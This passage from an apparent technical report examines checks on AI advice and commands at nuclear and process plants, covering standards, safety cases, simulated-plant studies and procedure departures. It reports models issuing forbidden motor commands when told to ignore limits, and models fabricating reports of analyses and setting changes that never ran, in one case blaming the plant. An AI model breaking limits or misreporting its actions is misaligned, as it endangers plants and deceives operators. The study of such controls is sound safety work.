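Other hazardous industries commonly follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for process plants such as refineries. Nuclear plants have their own related standards. These standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

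IEC 61511 distinguishes the basic control system, which keeps the process running normally, from the safety instrumented system, which brings it to a safe state when something goes wrong. Designers must keep the second independent enough that a failure of the first does not compromise it. The standard also limits how much credit an ordinary control system can get. Analysts may not assume that its dangerous failures occur less often than once in 100,000 hours, however good its record. Over a year, that is

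8,760 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.09 failures.

If the owner can tolerate a serious accident once in 10,000 years, the safety system may fail in no more than about

0.0001 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 0.0011

of the cases in which it has to act, or about one in 900. This falls within safety integrity level 2 on a scale from 1 to 4, where each level allows a tenth of the failures of the one before.

If an AI adjusts the controls and makes one error a year that only the safety system can stop, the permitted share of failures drops to 0.0001, or one in 10,000, at the demanding end of level 3. Separation therefore allows a plant to use AI without proving that the AI is safe, but the plant still has to know roughly how often the AI goes wrong. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is more restrictive about AI inside the safety system, and does not recommend using AI to correct faults in software at levels 2 to 4.

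Cybersecurity agencies have reached a similar position. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology, meaning the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. They recommend human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI needs no standing access to the network. The guidance is not binding, but a plant that ignored it would struggle to justify that decision after an accident.

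The EU AI Act is binding, but it requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. These include safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. AI in a nuclear power plant might qualify if its failure could endanger people, but a tool for searching old event reports probably would not. Classification depends on a system's intended use, so two plants that use the same language model for different purposes could have different duties.

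Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). High-risk duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including electricity supply, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

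Designing a stop button is much easier than ensuring that someone will know when to press it. Bye asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" He doubts that operators need to see inside a model, and gives more weight to whether they can follow the reasons for its conclusions. For example, if the water level in a steam generator is falling, the operator needs to know that the AI has assumed a stuck valve, and how to test that assumption.

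### Where the safety claim rests

A safety justification, often called a safety case, is the argument and evidence that a plant is safe enough. Whoever writes one for a plant that uses AI support has to decide whether to argue that the AI is reliable enough or that conventional systems will keep the plant safe when the AI is wrong, and the two claims need different evidence.

| Matter to prove | If the claim rests on the AI | If it rests on conventional systems |
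|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The AI acts correctly in every situation where safety depends on it | The plant can withstand the worst command that the AI can send |
| Failures | The AI's failure rate is low enough, including in rare conditions | The AI does not call on protection too often, and protection works when needed |
| Data | The training and test data represent the plant, including its faults | Protection does not rely on data that the AI can alter |
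| Changes | Each new version of the model is still safe enough | A new model cannot get around the old restrictions |

The first claim is hard to prove, according to research published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the British regulator, because AI applications generally lack a full specification of what they should do and reach decisions in opaque ways. Both problems make hazards difficult to analyse. Testing is also limited, partly because a tester without a specification may not know whether an answer is right.

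Some AI systems are easier to assess than others. Bye points out that some machine-learning software reliably gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can treat it much like other software. A small model that estimates one temperature from three sensors is easier to assess than a language model that interprets alarms, readings and procedures, because its task is far more clearly defined and engineers can compare its answers with measurements. However, Verma and Williams found only limited work on safety cases for AI in high-hazard industries, and the two examples they cite concern hypothetical systems.

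The second claim is usually the better choice, but conventional systems do not cover every danger. When a tube in a steam generator breaks, for instance, radioactive coolant leaks into the steam system. Automatic equipment can shut down the reactor and inject water, but on many plants the crew has to identify the damaged steam generator and isolate it. If an AI persuades them to isolate the wrong one, an interlock may not correct the mistake, so the safety claim in this case depends on the crew.

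The plant would then have to show that operators can still isolate the right steam generator in time when the AI is wrong. Simulator trials with planted errors could provide evidence. Showing that the AI cannot move a valve would not be enough. The same applies to AI that is first used outside the control room. Bye regards engineers' use of AI to search past events as raising few regulatory concerns, but thinks the concerns return if the same search gives operators live advice.

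A safety claim can also rest on the check between the AI and the plant. This is more promising than relying on the AI, because engineers can analyse the check's fixed logic. But if the operating company relies on the check to prevent an accident, it has to prove that the check works, probably under the rules for safety-related equipment. If the company uses the check only to avoid needless shutdowns, it can accept weaker evidence and rest the safety claim on the interlocks and the protection system.

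Owners should record the choice for each function, because it can change without anyone noticing. A plant might install an AI adviser as an optional extra and find after three years that the crew handles faults faster with it. If management then removes an operator from the shift or accepts a smaller margin, safety now depends on the adviser. The original justification would no longer be valid, even though the software had not changed.

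## How well have such constraints worked in tests?

Few studies have run the same AI with and without a check on its proposals and measured the effect on a plant. *OperAItor* is probably the most thorough, although it uses a simulated plant and small language models.

### The plant and its faults

The plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a heated reactor, and a distillation column separates the acetone. It has eight automatic controllers, 22 alarms, five pairs of pumps (one running and one on standby in each pair) and 11 interlocks, six of which stop the plant. The AI can change a controller's target or the production rate, start a standby pump, or request auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling.

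Each of the 20 scenarios has one, two or three faults, such as a stopped pump, a pressure sensor that reads low, a loss of cooling in the column's condenser or a leaking drum. The researchers first ran each scenario with nobody intervening and noted when the plant stopped. In the scored runs, they kept the faults going for at least ten minutes beyond that moment, so the AI could not succeed just by waiting.

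Without the AI, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. The loss compared with fault-free operation was about $399,000, but this figure depends on invented prices, including a charge of $20,000 for each stop. The charges alone come to

18 × 20,000 = $360,000,

or 90% of the loss, so the dollar figures mostly count the stops again.

Most stops also mean that an interlock worked as intended. The study therefore measures avoidable shutdowns, like the reactor trip in the running example, and provides little evidence about accidents.

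### Five ways to check a proposal

Each proposal contains up to three commands. Every command must pass a basic test that checks that the command and its target exist and that the value is within the permitted range. The five versions of the system differ in what they do after this test.

In one version, the software carries out the first proposal that passes the basic test, with no further check. In another, a second call to the same language model is instructed to assess whether the proposal addresses the suspected fault, changes conditions in the right direction, is proportionate and keeps the plant away from its limits.

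The third version uses a digital twin to forecast the next 30 minutes. It searches for a proposal that would clear the fault's symptoms for at least two minutes without breaking a limit or setting off a new high-priority alarm. If it finds none, it compares the proposals with doing nothing. It ranks forecasts without a stop first, then those with a later stop, then those that leave fewer problems unresolved.

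The last two versions use ADMIT (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions), which *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) sets out as a series of numbered tests. The AI has to submit a record with each proposal, naming its evidence, the hazard it addresses and the procedure steps it has completed. One version applies tests T0 to T3, and the other adds T4.

| Test | What the software looks for | A proposal it would refuse |
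|---|---|---|
| T0 | A complete record that refers only to things that exist | Bypass an interlock |
| T1 | The measurements that this command requires, taken from the software's own record | Release reactor gas without citing the pressure |
| T2 | The relevant hazard | Cut production without naming the danger it would reduce |
| T3 | Authority, operating mode, procedure steps, confidence and a way to reverse the action | Change a pressure target without first verifying the sensor |
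| T4 | An acceptable 30-minute forecast | Lower a drum's level target so far that the drum runs empty |

A proposal that fails any test is rejected, however well it does on the others. Misra and colleagues also define an overall score, in which T3, the test of whether a proposal stays within the AI's authority, has a weight of 0.20. Simply adding up the weighted scores could give 0.80 to a proposal that exceeded the AI's authority but was otherwise perfect, whereas under their rule it gets no score. The AI cannot gain authority by arguing that it needs more. When the evidence is poor, asking for verification, holding, or passing the decision to a person counts as a proper response.

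T4 measures how much of the normal distance to a limit remains:

margin = (limit − value) ÷ (limit − normal value).

Reactor pressure is normally 3.0 bar, and the plant stops if it reaches 4.35 bar. Suppose pressure would peak at 3.6 bar if the AI did nothing and at 3.9 bar if it acted. Acting would reduce the margin from 0.56 to 0.33, a loss of 0.22 before rounding. T4 rejects any proposal that would reduce the smallest margin by more than 0.2, so it would reject this one even though 3.9 bar is below the limit.

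### Plant stops with and without checks

The researchers tested the models GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. In the main comparison, the model made a decision after an alarm or an abnormal reading, and decided again only if there was a new high-priority alarm or another pump failed. In an earlier series, GPT-5 nano could decide again every five minutes. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios.

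| Model | No further check | Language model as judge | Digital twin | ADMIT T0–T3 | ADMIT T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding every five minutes | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

For three of the models in *OperAItor*, nearly all the gain came from letting the AI act through a restricted set of commands, and further checking added almost nothing. These models had seven stops each with no further check, down from 18 without the AI. With checked proposals, they had 5–8 stops, as the paper's summary reports, and averaged 6.8 over the four kinds of check. Their average saving was about $234,000 without further checks and $236,000 with them.

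Most versions of the system failed in the same seven scenarios, four with a loss of condenser cooling and three with a leaking drum. The three larger models had probably already recovered from the other eleven, so a check had little left to improve.

Eight of those eleven involve a stopped pump with a healthy standby. Many real plants use a fixed rule, without AI, to start the standby automatically. Vyas and colleagues say that a language model is the wrong tool when existing rules cover the problem. The study compares the AI only with doing nothing, so it cannot show how much the AI would add to a well-automated plant. Misra and colleagues list comparisons with operators and rule-based advice among their next steps.

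Llama 3.2 3B gained far more from ADMIT's fixed rules, going from 13 stops to seven. Four of the six avoided stops probably came from the four scenarios with a single stopped pump, where the unchecked model did nothing and the ADMIT version started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. Blocking harmful actions cannot explain these four, because the unchecked model took no action. Filling in the record and reading the reasons for refusal may have guided the model to a useful command, but the experiment does not separate this effect from that of the rules themselves.

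Using a language model as a judge is hard to recommend on this evidence. It prevented one stop in one series, made no difference in two, and caused two extra stops in each of the other series. In the series with repeated decisions, it approved some actions that led to a stop and refused others that might have helped.

### Where a forecast caught the mistake

The series with repeated decisions provides the clearest cases for checking the AI. In one scenario, a drum that holds liquid from the top of the column was leaking. The unchecked AI lowered the target for the drum's level, so the controller drew out more liquid. The plant stopped at minute 23, but would have run until minute 46 if the AI had done nothing. The digital twin version reduced production and the flow from the drum back to the column, so the drum still held liquid when the leak ended.

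When a hydrogen valve lost capacity, a similar mistake developed more slowly. The unchecked AI repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure target. The plant kept running through the fault but stopped at about minute 237, after the valve had recovered, because the drum had run low.

Both cases involve a permitted command with a harmful effect elsewhere in the plant. Giving the model more information did not reliably prevent such mistakes. In a small additional test, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini sometimes proposed sending more liquid from the drum to the column even though they had been told the drum was draining.

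The number of refusals is a poor measure of a check's quality. In the series with repeated decisions, the digital twin accepted the first proposal outright in only 3% of decisions, yet that version, which could still use a partial remedy, had one of the best results. ADMIT's refusals more often concerned problems in the record, such as a missing procedure step or a citation of evidence that the software did not have. Some of those refusals may have blocked good actions because their records were faulty.

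In a separate test, ADMIT blocked only 12 of 20 proposals that it should have refused. Of those 12, four were attempts to bypass protection, six lacked the required evidence and two skipped procedure steps. The study does not explain the other eight, which appear to have been wrongly accepted. ADMIT accepted all 20 proposals chosen as the best available, including some that handed the problem to a person.

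### Why a real plant would be harder

The researchers ran each combination of model, check and scenario only once, so small differences may be luck. Suppose checking had no effect and each scenario whose outcome changed was equally likely to get better or worse. GPT-5 nano's improvement from seven stops to five could come from only two changes, and both would be for the better one time in four. Llama's improvement from 13 stops to seven would require at least six changes, and if there were exactly six, all would be for the better one time in 64. Llama's result is therefore much more convincing, although picking the best of several comparisons makes it look somewhat stronger than it is.

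The digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its faults, so its forecasts included the drum leak even when the AI's diagnosis was wrong. A twin of a real plant would have to infer the leak from sensor data. If it missed the leak, its forecast might show no harm from lowering the level target.

The tests also paused the plant's clock during each decision, which matters in the fastest scenarios. When the pump returning liquid to the column fails, the plant stops after 6.9 minutes. In a separate test, the monitoring software took two minutes to confirm this fault, which would leave about five minutes for a decision. GPT-5 nano with T0–T3 averaged 28 seconds per decision, but Qwen3 8B averaged 336 seconds with the digital twin and 398 with T0–T4. With the clock running, the plant would probably have stopped before Qwen3 8B reached a decision in either setup.

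All four models are small by the standards of late 2026, and a more capable model might make fewer mistakes for a check to catch. The test also uses simplified or invented chemistry and interlock settings.

The rules may also fit the test too well. Two of the people who developed ADMIT also wrote *OperAItor*, and the rule package for the plant contains the same 20 scenarios. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no held-out cases, meaning cases the rule writers have not seen. They have written rules for only two plants, both within one project, and plan to try a much larger simulated plant. They also warn that a verdict applies to one proposal under one version of one plant's rules and does not show that the plant is safe.

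### A safety check on motor commands

Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, tested a simpler check with more capable models. Their system analyses data at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, and can move the motors that position equipment in the beam. Before the software sends a motor command, it checks the allowed range, the limit switches, the size of the move, the speed and the duration.

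The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which the right response was to refuse. Some asked for a position outside the motor's range, and others told the AI to ignore all limits. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on these scenarios with a simulated motor controller. When the rules were only in the AI's instructions, 15 of the 200 runs produced a forbidden command, compared with none when the rules were in code.

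The comparison is good evidence for putting precise limits in code, particularly since all four models broke the rules at least once. But nine of the 15 violations were single moves of more than half the motor's travel, which are dangerous only if something is in the way, so the number of violations probably overstates the number of accidents avoided.

The result of 0 out of 200 is also weaker evidence than it appears. No scenario called for a command to be accepted, so software that refused every command would have achieved the same result. Park and colleagues' scripted refusals have the same weakness. Tripathi and colleagues' check will hinder a scientist who needs to move a detector across most of its range, and the test does not show how often that would happen.

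### Reports of actions that never happened

Checking an AI's commands does not prevent it from making false statements to the operator. Tripathi and colleagues found that models sometimes gave detailed descriptions, with tables and file sizes, of analyses that had never run. One cause was a gateway that could drop the AI's request without reporting it. Their software now checks for evidence that the requested tool ran. If there is none, it makes the AI try again, and after repeated failures it reports that nothing ran.

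*Narrow and Deep* (2026) found the same problem on real industrial equipment. Language models adjusted settings through a safety layer in tasks such as keeping the dew point of circulating air within a band. They reached the band in 12 of 14 runs, and every setting change went through the layer. In one run, however, the model issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, including four with values it claimed to have read back from the equipment. When it detected that the setting had not moved, it attributed this to the plant.

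The safety layer worked as designed in that run, since it had nothing to refuse. An operator who relied on the reports would still have been misled about the state of the plant. If the AI in the running example falsely reported that it had opened the feedwater valve, the crew could lose several of its ten minutes. The software should therefore confirm actions to the operator from its own records.

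Limits on the total change also mattered in these runs. In another run, the AI reached the limit on cumulative changes and kept requesting more, and the run ended after five refusals in a row. These results from real equipment are encouraging, but every run used the safety layer, so they cannot show what the models would have done without it.

### Advice with no separate check

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* reports a test of a GPT-4o assistant that is closer in subject to nuclear operation but covers much less. The testbed uses four electric heaters, with a total power of 15.7 kilowatts, instead of nuclear fuel. They warm a fluid that passes its heat through two further loops, and a motorised rod stands in for a control rod.

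The researchers' instructions to the model set limits of 80°C for the fluid and 200°C for the heaters. The model received the current values of 31 measurements and a digital twin's forecast, then answered a question about raising power. It only gave advice, and no separate software checked the answer.

The study prints only one of the assistant's answers, and it is sensible. The answer identifies the inserted rod, repeats both temperature limits and recommends a gradual change. It does not include the 5% steps and 30-second holds that the study credits to the assistant. The study also reports that the assistant flagged faulty readings that the researchers had added, such as negative flow rates, but gives no success rate.

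The example could not show whether the model would respect a limit when operating close to it, because the forecast temperatures, about 38°C for the fluid and 90°C for the heaters, were far below their limits. The model also accepted the forecast's heating power of 5.33 kilowatts, although the true value was 5.0. That error was harmless here, but nothing in the test would have caught a dangerous one.

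None of these tests measured whether an operator would notice bad advice.

### Scoring both kinds of error

A fair test of a check needs some proposals that it should refuse and some that it should accept. Each proposal has to be judged independently of the check, and then the two error rates are

wrongful acceptance rate = harmful proposals accepted ÷ all harmful proposals

wrongful refusal rate = useful proposals refused ÷ all useful proposals.

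*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) provides the numbers for such a calculation for software that checked completed customer-service tasks. In retail, the software rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones, so its wrongful acceptance rate was 54 ÷ 137 = 39% and its wrongful refusal rate was 16 ÷ 92 = 17%. On a smaller set of airline tasks, it also accepted 39% of the wrong results but rejected 7 of 17 correct ones, or 41%. Counting only the errors caught would hide this difference in wrongful refusals.

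The effect of the two error rates depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, and a check wrongly accepts 10% of harmful proposals and wrongly refuses 20% of useful ones.

| Proposals | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful | 5 | 45 |
| 950 useful | 760 | 190 |

The check prevents 45 harmful actions at the price of 190 useful ones. This is worthwhile if a harmful action costs more than

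190 ÷ 45 ≈ 4.2

times as much as losing a useful one. If a better model makes only five harmful proposals in 1,000, the same check prevents 4.5 on average and blocks 199 useful ones, so the ratio rises to about 44. A plant that upgrades its AI may therefore need to make its check less prone to wrongful refusals. For a limit that protects the fuel, the old check may still be worth having.

*OperAItor* does not measure either rate for the decisions in its main comparison. Because the plant is simulated, the researchers could do so fairly easily. They could copy the plant at each refusal, carry out the refused proposal in the copy and compare the result with what actually happened. This would show how many refusals had prevented a stop and how many had caused one.

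### How many trials are enough?

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. As with tests of a language model, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is the value at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time. For 200 trials,

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%.

If none of *n* trials fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, so a plant would need about 3,000 trials for a bound of one in 1,000. If one trial failed, it would need about 4,700 in total.

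At 28 seconds per decision, as with GPT-5 nano and ADMIT's fixed rules, 3,000 trials would take only about 23 hours. It would be harder to find 3,000 independent situations that represent what the plant will face; *OperAItor* has 20. A bound of one in a million, roughly the failure rate that Bye says nuclear process control needs, would require three million situations and more than two and a half years at the same speed.

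The 1.5% bound also does not apply directly to Tripathi and colleagues' 200 runs, because the runs repeated the same 50 scenarios with four models. If the models request the same forbidden move, the code responds the same way each time, so the repetitions add little information about the code. Fifty independent trials would give a bound of 5.8%, but that assumes the scenarios were a random sample of dangerous requests, and the researchers wrote them to cover eight kinds of failure they already knew about.

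### What a proof adds

Engineers can sometimes test fixed rules on every possible case, as with the four sensors of a protection system. The motor check's five tests have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of pass and fail, and the software should accept only the one in which all five pass. By trying all 32, engineers can determine without statistical error whether the software combines the results correctly. They still need to verify each test, for example with values just inside and just outside its limit.

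A mathematical proof can cover rules that have too many cases to test individually. Sankar and colleagues prove that their software allows a command only if at least one rule permits it, no rule forbids it, every requirement holds and the evaluation runs without an error. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proves both that its gate accepts no action that breaks the written policy and that it refuses no action that satisfies the policy and stays within the permitted risk.

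Both error rates are then zero, but only when measured against the rules. If an engineer typed the wrong threshold, the proof is still valid. Tests on a plant or a good simulator can reveal that the threshold lets harmful actions through, which repeating the proof cannot do.

Forecasts are harder to verify in this way. The simulated plant in *OperAItor* has 113 variables, most of which can take any value within a range, so nobody can try every state. An engineer could prove that T4 refuses whenever the predicted margin falls by more than 0.2, but the prediction's accuracy depends on how well the model matches the plant, which the engineer still has to check by comparing forecasts with measurements.

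## What if the procedure is wrong or does not fit the situation?

Procedures and limits cover the situations their writers foresaw, but serious accidents often involve something they did not, such as two faults at once or a misleading instrument. The AI would be least useful in these accidents, when the crew most needs help. A strict check may apply its rules correctly and still reject the right action because no step calls for it, and it may accept the wrong action because a step does.

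This matters more when nobody else can act. If the check blocks the AI from taking an action, a crew can still take it by hand, so they lose the AI's advice and perhaps some time. At a reactor with nobody on site, the action may not happen at all.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open on the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that controls the pressure of the reactor coolant. Coolant escaped through the valve and pressure fell, but the water level in the pressurizer rose. The plant's written instructions prohibited the crew from filling the pressurizer completely except for pressure tests, because without steam in it they would lose control of the pressure. The emergency cooling pumps started automatically after about two minutes. Less than three minutes later, the crew stopped one pump and reduced the flow from the other to keep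 the water level down.

At Three Mile Island, a check that enforced the rule about pressurizer level would have accepted the crew's decision to turn off the pumps, and would probably have refused an AI's proposal to restart them. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the local watchdog group TMIA, the reactor lost some 32,000 gallons of coolant in the first 100 minutes, over a third of the coolant system's capacity. The accident would have stayed minor if the crew had left the pumps on, but about half the core melted.

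But the accident is also evidence for following procedures. Another plant procedure required the crew to close a backup valve if the drain pipe below the relief valve got hotter than 130°F. The pipe was much hotter than that, but it had run hot for some time because of a small leak, and the crew had grown used to it. Closing the backup valve would have stopped the loss of coolant.

The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that deficient training had left the staff unprepared, that they then made some improper decisions and failed to take some correct actions, and that the procedures were unclear. One rule favoured less water and another would have revealed the leak, and the crew needed a diagnosis to see which mattered more. A check that only compares actions with procedures could not have supplied that diagnosis.

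At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, keeping to a limit may have made things worse. After the earthquake, the reactors tripped and unit 1's isolation condenser, which cools the reactor without pumps, started automatically. It cooled the reactor so fast that the operators switched it off and on to keep the cooling rate below 55°C an hour, a limit that protects the reactor vessel from thermal stress. The condenser was off when the tsunami flooded the power supplies. The operators then lost most of their instruments and controls, and could not tell whether it was working. Leaving it on might not have saved the reactor, because the loss of power also triggered a signal to close the condenser's valves. Respecting the limit was reasonable given what the operators knew at the time.

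The emergency procedures at Fukushima Daiichi assumed that the control room would have electricity and working instruments. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission found that parts of the diagrams in the severe accident manual were missing. Staff improvised by connecting car batteries to instruments and pumping in seawater with fire engines, but the cores of units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

Fukushima strongly supports having people who can improvise. It gives less support for removing the limits on AI, because the software would probably have lost power and instrument readings too. A check that refuses proposals when information is missing would have blocked nearly all of them, but without readings an AI would have had little basis for a good proposal.

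### Crews whose procedures ran out

Both accidents were extreme. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, a study for the NRC, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) looked for smaller gaps in procedures. Up to 11 crews from each of two plants faced two simulated emergencies during their regular retraining, which gave 38 cases to analyse. The researchers videotaped the crews and looked for actions that the procedures did not specify.

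In the first emergency, reactor coolant leaked into the residual heat removal system, which normally cools the reactor after shutdown. At one plant, the procedure included a step to find and isolate the leak but no guidance on how to do it. The other plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but the transfers between procedures did not always lead crews to it. Crews that reached it found that it did not cover a second leak, from the residual heat removal system into another cooling system. Most crews looked for the leaks using diagrams and alarm printouts, while trying to move quickly through the procedures towards the one for cooling down the plant. Some realised that they were in an unproductive loop and found another path.

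A procedure graph copied faithfully from the second plant's documents would have the same gap. If an AI proposed going directly to the right procedure, the check would reject the move because the graph has no such link. Comparing the graph with the written procedure would not reveal the problem, because the two would match.

In the second emergency, the steam generators lost their feedwater while a relief valve on the pressurizer leaked. At one plant the crews restored feedwater and then, as the procedures required, returned to the reactor trip procedure they had been using. Some of its steps would have cut off the feedwater again. Most crews recognised this and did not follow those steps. A strict check would have wrongly accepted an AI's proposal to carry out such a step and wrongly refused its proposal to skip it.

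At the other plant, feedwater never returned. A caution in the procedure let crews start a safety system at their discretion if conditions "degraded". Starting it would have dealt with the leaking valve but might have delayed the recovery of feedwater. Most crews did not realise they had this choice, and few showed signs of weighing it. Most waited until conditions were bad enough to meet a more explicit criterion.

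Crews made other errors of judgement too. At the plant that had restored feedwater, two crews at first attributed the falling readings to the cooldown and decided not to start the safety system, although a valve was leaking. In every scenario, at least one crew (about 10%) struggled to identify the problem and respond properly.

Roth and colleagues designed the scenarios to be demanding, so the results show that procedures can leave gaps, but not how often they do. Plants have also had more than 30 years to revise those procedures. The researchers expect similar gaps in other emergencies. This is plausible because the gaps had general causes, such as simultaneous faults and conflicting goals.

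In earlier work more directly relevant to AI, researchers on the same project gave two versions of the first emergency to the Cognitive Environment Simulation, a program that imitates some of an operator's reasoning. The program detected disturbances sooner than crews of training instructors and traced their implications more thoroughly. The procedures strongly governed what the crews did, and the crews worked on the diagnosis mainly when the procedures left them time. The program had no such restriction. The comparison was small and used a very different kind of AI, but it is a good reason to let AI diagnose outside the current procedure even if it may act only within it.

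### Strict compliance or adaptation?

Covering every contingency in a procedure would add branches, and each branch is another place where a crew could get lost or an engineer could make an encoding mistake. Some people think that operators in an emergency should simply read the steps and carry them out, and that a gap calls for a better procedure. They reason that procedure writers had months and a safety analysis, whereas the crew has minutes and may be wrong about what has failed.

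A related defence of procedures is that symptom-based steps have to work acceptably for many accidents, including ones the crew has misdiagnosed, so their writers never meant them to be optimal. Even if an AI correctly identifies a faster route for the accident it has diagnosed, the crew might be wise to follow the slower procedure, because the diagnosis could be wrong.

People who stress adaptation, including Roth and colleagues, reply that someone has to recognise when the steps no longer fit. Roth and colleagues accept that emergency procedures have greatly reduced the need for crews to work out their own diagnosis and response, but conclude that the need remains. They suggest that training and control room displays should support those skills.

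The disagreement is partly about two quantities: how often procedures fail to fit, and how often people depart from good ones by mistake. Suppose that the procedure fits 980 of 1,000 emergencies, and that following it succeeds in those and fails in the other 20. A crew that uses its own judgement rescues 90% of the 20 but wrongly departs from the procedure in 3% of the 980, and each wrong departure fails. It then fails in

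20 × 0.1 + 980 × 0.03 ≈ 31

emergencies, so strict compliance is better. If wrong departures fall to 1%, the total drops to about 12 and judgement is better. The two approaches break even at about 1.8%. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. They could also differ between a crew and an AI, so it is consistent to trust a crew to adapt and hold its AI to the procedure.

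### When American operators may set the licence aside

Section 50.54(x) of the NRC's regulations allows a plant to depart from a licence condition or technical specification in an emergency. The action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* contains the same test for advanced reactors licensed under Part 53.

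The word "apparent" means a crew does not have to prove that no lawful alternative exists. But the rule is narrow. A crew could not use it to run past the 72-hour limit on a failed auxiliary feedwater train just to avoid losing a day's output.

Paragraph (y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure, as the NRC explained in a draft notice, *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008). If more senior staff are available, the decision passes to them, and they need neither a senior operator's licence nor a senior operator's agreement. A plant may choose to require both approvals, as an industry template for security plans did. Part 53 also allows a generally licensed operator to approve a departure at plants that use such operators. After any departure from the technical specifications under this rule, an existing plant has to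 notify the NRC as soon as practical and within an hour.

Senior people may not know the plant well. At Fukushima, a company official at the prime minister's office told the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, to stop injecting seawater into unit 1. Yoshida pretended to comply and kept the water flowing. A plant that writes its own rules for setting limits aside should keep the decision close to the people who can see the readings, even if the law allows someone more senior to make it.

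Most procedure steps are not licence conditions, so paragraph (x) is not a general rule about ignoring procedures. In ordinary work, plants usually tell staff to stop and consult a supervisor if they cannot carry out a step as written.

Software cannot approve a departure under either set of rules, because approval must come from a person with the required licence or authority. The rules do not address who may suggest one. Part 53 does give automation a role in preventing unsafe operation. A plant may vary its output to follow demand if an automated control system, a protection system with tighter limits, or an operator can immediately refuse demands that would threaten safe operation.

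### Should an AI ever propose a departure?

One argument in favour is that AI could make departures less common. The legal test depends on whether an action within the licence is apparent, and software may be able to try many permitted actions on a digital twin while a crew is still discussing the second. If one works, the crew does not have to depart from the licence. The software could also point out choices that the procedure already allows, such as the one most crews overlooked in the simulator.

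A ban on mentioning departures from procedure could also hide useful evidence. If a forecast shows that the next step will cut off feedwater, the crew should know, even if no procedure allows them to skip that step.

The argument against such proposals is that most of them might be wrong. Suppose that, in the same 1,000 emergencies, an AI proposes a good departure in 80% of the 20 that the procedure does not fit, and a bad one in 5% of the 980 that it does. It would then make 16 good proposals and 49 bad ones, so about three-quarters of its proposals to leave the procedure would be mistaken, even though it had judged the great majority of emergencies correctly.

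The AI's errors would also be hard to spot. A situation that the procedure writers did not foresee may be missing from the AI's training data too, and NAMAC's forecasts became much less reliable outside the data it was trained on. A stressed crew might follow a confident suggestion because it offered a solution. The senior operator who approved it would then have to justify departing from the procedure, even though nobody could fully reconstruct the AI's reasoning.

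On balance, an AI should always report a mismatch between a procedure step and the state of the plant, then look for a permitted alternative. If it finds none, it may describe a departure from the procedure to the crew, with the evidence for and against it, but it should not carry it out. At a remotely supervised reactor, a conventional protective system would probably have to take over at that point.

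### The reactor trip that the prototype refused

In a scripted test, Park and colleagues' software refused a reactor trip at step 1.2 because the trip was not linked to the current procedure context. The published entry gives no plant readings, so readers cannot tell from it whether a trip would have been necessary, harmless or costly.

The refusal was a successful test of the log, but the same rule would work poorly in a plant. Operators' authority to trip the reactor immediately does not come from the current step. Procedure writers do not repeat it in every step because operators already know it, so a graph built only from the steps will omit it.

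In the running example, the refusal might do little harm. If the AI proposes a trip when the steam generator level is 21%, the protection system will trip the reactor in about 30 seconds anyway. The refusal is more serious when the danger is something the protection system does not measure, such as a steam leak in a room where people are working. In the slides for their talk, Park and colleagues list as future work an interface for a human to review actions and accept or reject them. With that interface, an operator could see the proposed trip and act on it.

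A more direct remedy is a list of protective actions that the check permits at every step. The list needs conditions, because an action that is cautious in one accident can be harmful in another.

| Action | Why it is on the list | When it might do harm | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip the reactor | It stops the chain reaction | No auxiliary feedwater is available to cool the plant afterwards | At least one train is available |
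| Start safety injection | It replaces lost coolant | On many plants, the start signal also shuts off main feedwater | Another supply of feedwater is working |
| Isolate a steam generator | It contains a leak from a broken tube | The AI has chosen the wrong one | Two independent readings identify the same one |
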